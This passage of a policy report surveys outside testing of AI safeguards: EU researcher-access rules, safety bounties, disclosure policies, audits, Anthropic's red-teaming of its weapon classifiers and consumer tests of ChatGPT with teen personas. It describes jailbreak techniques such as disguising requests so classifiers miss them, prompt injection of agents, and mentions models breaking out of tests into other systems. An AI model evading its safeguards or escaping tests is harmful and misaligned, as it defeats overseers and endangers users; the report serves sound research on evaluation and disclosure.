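Researchers who apply for access under the European rules must promise to publish their results, whereas AI developers' closed bounties require participants to promise secrecy. A company that fears for its trade secrets can object to a request, but it doesn't make the final decision.

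The legal scholar Martin Husovec, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, reads the law as open to non-profit research bodies anywhere in the world, though sending personal data abroad can require an extra consultation with privacy regulators. An independent artist or a newspaper reporter would have trouble at the second step.

Article 40(12) separately covers data that is already public on the service. Researchers apply directly to the company, without vetting by a coordinator. The rule also applies to people at non-profits that aren't research organisations.

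Vetted access took years to become usable. The EU passed the DSA in 2022, but the Commission didn't adopt the detailed rules for vetting until July 2025. Late that year, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still reported "significant legal, technical, and organizational barriers".

### Whether a chatbot is covered

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so researchers can't yet use Article 40 of the Act to get data from it.

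Even then, it may not cover the whole product. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT doesn't search the web in many conversations. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. Most of the safeguards that outsiders test, such as refusing to help with a weapon, are in the chat function.

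The Digital Services Act (DSA) is easier to apply to generative AI when the AI is part of a service already designated under the act. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites. The Commission has also opened a separate DSA investigation of X over sexualised images made with Grok.

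Company data would show how often a safeguard fails for real users, which jailbreak tests can't measure. A vetted researcher might ask OpenAI how many complaints it received about dangerous medical answers in search, and what it changed afterwards. If OpenAI had never counted the complaints, it could object that it didn't have the data.

Article 40 doesn't permit anyone to attack a safeguard. Vetted researchers who tried to jailbreak ChatGPT would still be breaking OpenAI's terms. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the public-data rule will give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It isn't clear what counts as publicly accessible on a service that writes most of its answers for one person at a time, or whether researchers could prompt it automatically, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

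### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. This was its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, as Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks, which misled users, and its unreliable archive of advertisements.

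On the third ground, the Commission found that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's procedure for granting access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix this.

The decision concerned posts on a social network, so it doesn't oblige SpaceXSI to let outsiders jailbreak Grok. But it establishes that a company can break the law by accepting applications from researchers and then making access impractical. OpenAI will have to consider this when it designs its own procedure.

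Enforcement was slow, however. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, almost two years before the fine. AI developers replace their models far more often than that, so a researcher who won access after a similar dispute would probably study a different model from the one that prompted the request.

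## What developers have offered outside researchers since 2025

In February 2025, a Stanford HAI policy brief reported that no major AI developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its models. Since then, OpenAI has opened a bounty for safety flaws, a bug-bounty firm has written a safe harbor that any developer could adopt, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. All of these offers are voluntary, so testers have to read the terms closely to know what each one provides.

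### HackerOne's safe harbor

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made statement that a company can attach to its bounty or disclosure programme. HackerOne then puts a badge on the company's programme page, so researchers can see that the company has adopted the statement before they start.

HackerOne has offered a safe harbor for ordinary security research since 2022. It defines that research in much the same words as the Justice Department, so the safe harbor may not cover tests for bias. The new statement extends to "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues", which includes jailbreaks and probably tests for bias.

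A company that adopts the statement agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. According to HackerOne (2026), the company also grants "limited exemptions" from terms of service that would restrict the research and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim against them. These promises closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne cites the campaign's later papers among the recommendations it drew on.

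HackerOne also tells companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, refer to common practice in security research. A company may not withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement. This is a clear improvement on the "final and sole discretion" that Meta and Anthropic claimed in 2024, but HackerOne doesn't say who decides if the two sides still disagree.

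The hacking law prohibits access without authorization, so a company's written statement that it authorized the testing would make a charge under that law much harder to bring, although the company cannot make promises on a prosecutor's behalf.

The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and many companies rent their models. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and adopts the statement, it can authorize attacks on its chatbot, but it can't waive Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking. Anthropic might suspend the bank's account over the unusual traffic. Adoption also doesn't widen a programme's scope. If a company has listed its website for testing but not its model, the model stays off limits.

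HackerOne doesn't mention account suspensions in either the announcement or its guidance. The 2024 proposal asked for a separate promise on suspensions because legal protection had not kept anyone's account open, which weakens any argument that an exemption from the terms implies an exemption from the penalties.

HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version. It named no AI developer as an adopter at the launch. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but customers can decline the AI version.

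### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a programme for problems that could cause real harm without qualifying as security vulnerabilities, which is close to the "flaw bounties" that Longpre and Appel had called for a year earlier. It covers:

- agents, meaning AI products that act on a user's behalf, when they take harmful actions or when text planted by an attacker hijacks them (a "prompt injection");
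- leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, including information about how its models reason;
- ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban or a block on automated use.

OpenAI treats ordinary jailbreaks as out of scope, giving as examples those that make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. For some graver harms, including biological weapons, it runs private campaigns from time to time and invites researchers to apply. A person who finds a dangerous jailbreak between campaigns needs an exception to be paid. OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it gives a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

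The second condition favours flaws that resemble software bugs. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions over weeks of conversation, the harm may be severe, but the developer has no single line of code to correct. Such a flaw could fail OpenAI's test because it is hard to fix, which is a poor reason to exclude reports of it.

OpenAI also requires a reported prompt injection to work at least half the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes and gives the reporter a clear standard to meet. But an attack that works only one time in ten, planted on a web page that a thousand agents read, would still hijack about a hundred of them.

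In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't give reward amounts, say whether researchers may publish, or promise to leave their accounts alone. The lack of that promise is a problem for anyone who wants to show that a banned user can get back in. On its general security page, OpenAI tells people who report a security incident that the information "must be shared unconditionally". This seems to mean that they can't attach terms such as a publication deadline, although OpenAI doesn't expressly forbid publishing later.

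The private biology campaigns are stricter, since they require the non-disclosure agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise.

OpenAI also maintains a network of outside red teamers, who may bring expertise the company lacks but don't choose the questions they work on. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members, commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

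### When a finder may publish

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several channels, and a researcher's right to publish depends on which one they use:

| Channel | Who can use it | Jailbreaks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone may apply | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Not addressed in the announcement |
| OpenAI's biology campaigns | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Included | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
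| Anthropic's vulnerability policy | Anyone acting in good faith | Written for security flaws | After coordinating the timing |
| Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Included | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber channel | Anyone | Included, for cyberattacks | After agreeing on the timing |

In its general vulnerability policy, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic says, "We fully support researchers’ right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." It asks researchers to notify the company first and coordinate the disclosure date. The terms CyberScoop quotes set no fixed deadline, so it is unclear when a researcher who can't agree on a date with the company could go ahead and publish.

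The same policy applies rules for software that fit AI models poorly. Researchers may do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful intrusion is enough to prove that a website has a hole, but one success against a safeguard that fails some of the time proves very little. The policy also protects only people who test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, so a journalist who is also looking for a story might not qualify.

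Other developers have offered less. SpaceXSI still requires written consent from testers outside its red team, and Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks.

### Whether the money buys silence

Barton-Cooper, Gleave and other critics of closed bounties worry that developers use them to hide failures. The case for paid programmes is that they get flaws fixed. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that organizations "find problems earlier" by openly authorizing AI testing. HackerOne earns its money from such programmes, but the reasoning is sound. A developer can fix a flaw only if it receives the details and someone on its staff reads them. A bounty brings in the details and gives staff a reason to read them. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI, which went unanswered, was not sent to a paid programme.

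Anthropic allows finders to publish Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks later, so it evidently thinks it can repair at least some jailbreaks without finders keeping them secret permanently.

The danger of a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons is a good reason to keep the prompts secret indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to hide that a safeguard failed, how long the repair took, or whether a later test got past the safeguard again.

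Closed bounties may also distort what the public knows about safeguards. Few people can find a universal jailbreak. A closed programme offers them money, permission to test and someone at the company to read their report. Without it, they would have to break the terms of service and might lose their accounts. If the best testers choose the bounty, published research will contain mostly weaker attacks, and readers may conclude that the safeguards are stronger than they are, even if no developer suppresses anyone's work.

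Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing how many valid reports each programme received, how many problems they fixed, how long the fixes took and how often the attack still worked on retest. These figures wouldn't help an attacker. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a bounty leads to repairs or mainly keeps researchers quiet.

### Transluce's rules for its own findings

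Some evaluators now set their own terms instead of waiting for developers to set them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy separates two kinds of flaw that developers' programmes often treat as one.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon help someone do concrete harm, and has a feasible technical fix. Most are ordinary software flaws, but the category also includes universal jailbreaks and the most serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

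A behavioural flaw is a pattern in how a model treats people, such as flattering them, manipulating them or giving bad answers about mental health. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep customers from choosing a safer product.

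Boucher's Midjourney finding would probably count as behavioural under Transluce's rules, so he could have gone straight to the press, as he did. The 2024 proposal included a wait of up to 90 days.

The line is less clear for jailbreaks. Transluce's definition requires a specific and feasible fix, but developers often can't fully fix a universal jailbreak. Transluce names universal jailbreaks in the category anyway. Otherwise, the worst flaws would get the least notice because they were the hardest to fix.

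Transluce may deny advance notice to a company that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. Early notice gives a developer time to work on a fix and prepare a public response, so Transluce can use it as leverage with companies that ban testers. But withholding notice also denies users the protection of an early fix. Under its policy, Transluce can limit the harm by leaving dangerous details out of what it publishes, whether or not the company cooperates.

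Another exception lets Transluce withhold some of its attack prompts, even from the developer, so that it can later check whether a repair works on attacks the developer hasn't seen. Raji and Buolamwini had no withheld tests when they retested the facial-analysis programs, so they couldn't rule out that the companies had tuned their software to the test.

If a developer gives Transluce special access under a non-disclosure agreement, Transluce promises only to follow "the spirit of this policy" as far as the agreement permits. The policy's 60-day limit is therefore most binding when Transluce works as an ordinary customer, without the developer's help.

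### A common standard for evaluators

Transluce wrote its policy partly to comply with AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", a standard published in December 2025. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes as a network of independent evaluators "working in the public interest". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including Transluce, METR, the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

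AEF-1 is meant to set minimum requirements for evaluations described as independent. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find and follow it. A developer negotiating with a member of the forum therefore knows in advance what the evaluator normally does with a finding, and the evaluator can cite the standard if the developer asks for more secrecy. Transluce reads the standard as allowing some secrecy, since it considers its own policy's exception for binding agreements compatible with AEF-1.

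The forum can't make a developer accept its terms, and its members have written rules for themselves much as the developers have. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. The endorsement could matter if the Office has to decide whether a developer has given evaluators the "adequate free access" that the EU's code of practice describes.

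*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses a more demanding test of independence, which is whether evaluators can "publish, replicate and continue the evaluation". The paper holds that independence depends on who controls the computers, data, funding and model access, as well as on the evaluator's own conduct. It examines Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record didn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position might report honestly on the first test but be unable to run a second.

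### What an auditor could see

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a "frontier AI audit", which is quite different from a bounty or a jailbreak test. Specialists with secure access to a company's private information would check its safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse of the model, unintended behaviour, stolen data and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

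Suppose a developer claims that its offline monitoring catches most people who seek help with a weapon. An outsider could test this only by asking for such help and waiting for a ban, whereas an auditor could read the logs, sample conversations, interview staff and count the cases the monitor missed. Brundage and colleagues call tests of public products valuable but insufficient, and they are right about claims like this one.

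They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, draws on more private information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that, so even a well-run audit still has to take some of the company's claims on trust.

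Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its filters at any time. An audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. An outsider who repeats a simple test every month could help by noticing when something has changed.

Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would get the full audit report, and regulators might too. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, so the public would see less of an audit than of an outside researcher's paper. Much of the material is sensitive enough to justify this, but readers couldn't check the auditor's work and would have to rely on the auditor's independence.

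Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. They suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or making them wait before taking a job with a company they assessed, as banking supervisors and the nuclear industry do. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have companies pay into a shared fund that supports the assessors. A shared fund addresses financial dependence more directly than rotation does, because an auditor who loses one client for being harsh would still get paid.

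Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they propose. Developers, for their part, would benefit from keeping audits optional. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes them as a complement to the companies' internal teams. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how much to show them.

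### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to hire an auditor. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, the company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team checks the controls. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure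 the problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit.

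Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards have to be in place. A strong auditor could use that month to tell a company that its draft standards are too weak, while a weak one could wait for the final version and then confirm that the company had met it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, which would make the second outcome less likely.

The auditors' brief is also narrower than the questions outsiders have asked. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That would cover a failed weapons filter, but it might not cover Southen's finding that an image generator reproduces film stills, unless the developer had meant to prevent it.

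The auditors will report to the board committee. None of the dated commitments Stan lists requires a company to name its auditor, disclose what it pays or publish the findings. A company could still do all three, and investors may press for it.

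## Anthropic's public tests of its safety classifiers

Anthropic, which signed the accord, had been paying outsiders since 2024 to attack the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published the results, redesigned the classifiers and had people attack the new version, so this is one of the few cases with figures from before and after a redesign.

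### How the 2025 classifiers worked

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers built the first version. They began with a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

A model without safety training then wrote large numbers of questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The researchers had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to block everything that mentions a chemical. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

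The researchers trained two classifiers on this material, one for requests and one for answers. The second scores each answer as Claude writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a set limit.

### The closed bounty

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first test in the summer of 2024. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered them a prize of up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. An automated grader passed each answer that had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

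Participants submitted 113 reports and earned a total of $95,000. No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic usually describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours", the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720 hours.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the answer, and they didn't count it as one. That is a fair way to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would still have got the text. Anthropic has since said that it treats such failures as genuine vulnerabilities.

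The more serious problem was that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so many requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would have held up.

Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a less strict version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks. Claude blocked 14% of them alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They increased computation by 23.7%. The same method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules covered all four kinds of weapon, a figure Anthropic quotes much less often.

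### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the paper, gives the results, which stand beside those of the bounty here:

| | Closed bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | People Anthropic invited | Anyone |
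| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Answered every question | No report | 4 participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Prize money | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 participants as those who got past the classifiers on the first question, so more people probably tried. On the first day, an interface bug let some participants advance without a real jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

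Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four was a two-person team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who had the universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the other winners needed several jailbreaks to clear the levels.

Those five days are limited evidence of how well the classifiers resisted attack. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The winners each spent at least 33 hours on the task, and 50 on average. Someone who started when Anthropic announced the prizes would have had to work very long days to finish much sooner.

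The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon could learn this only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its live product it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The challenge was harder in another way, because participants had only a week and real attackers could take longer.

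The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasons that a novice needs reliable help with dozens of steps, so a jailbreak that works on only a few questions wouldn't help them much. This is plausible for a novice but much less so for a trained chemist stuck on one step. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. The company still distinguished between universal and narrower jailbreaks in June 2026, as Willison noted during the dispute over Fable 5.

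### Retraining on the outsiders' attacks

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind. They were smaller than the ones the public had attacked, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to beat.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring how useful the outsiders' work was. Its researchers split about 16,000 prompts from the closed bounty into an earlier and a later half. They then applied Anthropic's usual quick repair, training a new classifier on variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though releasing one to customers could take days.

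The repair raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones, and this kind of repair works best when they do.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, first on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then on Opus 4.

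### What changed in the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next generation of classifiers in January 2026. The paper explains that the second classifier in the older design saw Claude's answer without the request that led to it. Attackers could therefore disguise a conversation so that neither half looked harmful alone.

Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that lowered the score less.

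Anthropic's first remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious flaws but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The first classifier can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

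Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations, much like the first stage of the screening on Fable 5. Claude computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

### The two generations side by side

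For a fair comparison, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and had people attack it too. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| | Older design, rebuilt | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Model it guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
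| Attempts by red teamers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious flaws | 13 | 1 |
| Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0051 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all 8 questions | 4 | 0 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the successor.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the system in the 2025 paper.

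The improvement in false positives is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the drop is just under a third when measured against the rebuilt system. Two intermediate versions refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. All these rates count every refusal on real traffic, including any that were justified, so the true share of harmless requests blocked is somewhat lower.

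Whether the successor is much harder to break is less certain, because the numbers of flaws are so small. If it had been exactly as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. For jailbreaks that answer all eight questions, the expected number is 1.1, and a count of zero would happen about a third of the time. (These sums treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may try thousands of variations on an idea.)

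The evidence is better for the general approach of reading requests and answers together than for the final product. The three newer versions, which all work this way, had a combined 8 serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. By the same rough estimate, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% or 5% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the test before red teamers reached the successor. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000. The last two changes should have helped the attackers, but the new questions could have been easier or harder. Anthropic also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have discouraged reports of jailbreaks that answered only six or seven questions. Attempts also stopped using up participants' credits. If participants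 responded by making more attempts per idea, the number of flaws per thousand attempts would fall even if the safeguard were no stronger. And the newer classifiers guarded a newer Claude, which may have been better at refusing on its own.

A system can have universal jailbreaks even if a bounty finds none. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the intermediate two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. Britain's AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In February 2026, the institute reported universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

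### How much outsiders contributed

The clearest credit goes to government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American and British institutes found a universal jailbreak that led the company to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. Anthropic doesn't say outright that this restructuring produced the 2026 design. But the institutes' findings included disguises very similar to those Cunningham and colleagues set out to stop, and the successor paper thanks both institutes for testing versions of the system.

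These testers worked under agreements with Anthropic, which gave them unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores, and they were in daily contact with its staff at critical times. In this report's terms, they were closer to contracted evaluators than to ordinary customers, so their success supports giving testers deep access more than it supports public testing.

The public challenge had exposed a related weakness in February 2025, when some winners got disguised text past the output classifier. Anthropic promised to use what it learned. The winners' attacks probably influenced the redesign, but the company hasn't published anything that separates their contribution from the institutes'.

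Outsiders also supplied data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. They chose exchanges by people whose attacks were not in the training data, which implies that other people's attacks were.

The cost savings came mostly from work inside the company. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already studied how to detect jailbreaks from computations the model already performs. Newer underlying models also helped. Red teamers had no reason to work on lowering computing costs, and without those savings the better classifier might have been too expensive to use widely.

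Outsiders, most of them selected and paid by Anthropic, found weaknesses, and employees worked out how to fix them with tradeoffs the company would accept. The published figures don't show more precisely how much each group contributed. Measuring that would require retraining a version of the classifiers without the outsiders' attacks and testing it against the same people.

### What Anthropic controlled

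Anthropic chose the subject, the questions, the grader and the definition of success. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority of target queries". The one serious flaw in the successor yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, a majority. But in its results, Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that yield answers to all eight, so it reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

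No outsider can check how the grader scored that attack or how close it came. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, bar participants from publishing jailbreaks and from disclosing the test questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit, and it decides at its sole discretion which jailbreaks reveal enough to earn a reward.

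The tests also measured only how well the classifiers work when they are switched on. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months the bioweapon classifiers had not run on exchanges with contractors, a gap Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report. Jailbreaking the public product could not have revealed this gap.

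## Consumer groups' tests of chatbots and AI toys used by children

Campaign groups choose their own questions and test what the public can buy, whereas Anthropic chose the questions and set the grading rules when outsiders attacked its classifiers. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested what ChatGPT tells teenagers. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer-advocacy group, tested talking AI toys. Both groups tested again after the companies responded.

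### Three invented 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT through three accounts, each registered to an invented American 13-year-old. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and spent up to two hours per account talking to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. ChatGPT often gave warnings, but it also drew up dangerously restrictive diets and wrote goodbye notes for a suicidal persona. When it refused, researchers could change its answer by giving an innocent-sounding reason for asking. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

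A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that software developers use. They labelled an answer harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", even if it came with a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. By this standard, 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53%, were harmful. The rate was 66% for prompts about eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

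The API test collected 1,200 answers by running each of 60 prompts 20 times, but the repeats added little information because 24 of the prompts never drew a harmful answer and the other 36 drew one about 89% of the time. A different list of 60 similar prompts could easily have moved the overall rate by ten points either way.

The rate also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Some have harmless, honest answers, such as whether skin-picking delays healing or whether steroids make people taller. Others, such as a request for a month of near-starvation diets, call for a refusal and an offer of help. CCDH printed its core prompts, so anyone can dispute the selection or repeat the test.

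OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same questions

OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August and promoted it as an advance in safety. CCDH sent 120 prompts on the same subjects to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52.

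| CCDH's test | Model | Access | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | Consumer app, in long conversations | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | API | 638 of 1,200 (53%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | API | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | API | 63 of 120 (53%) |

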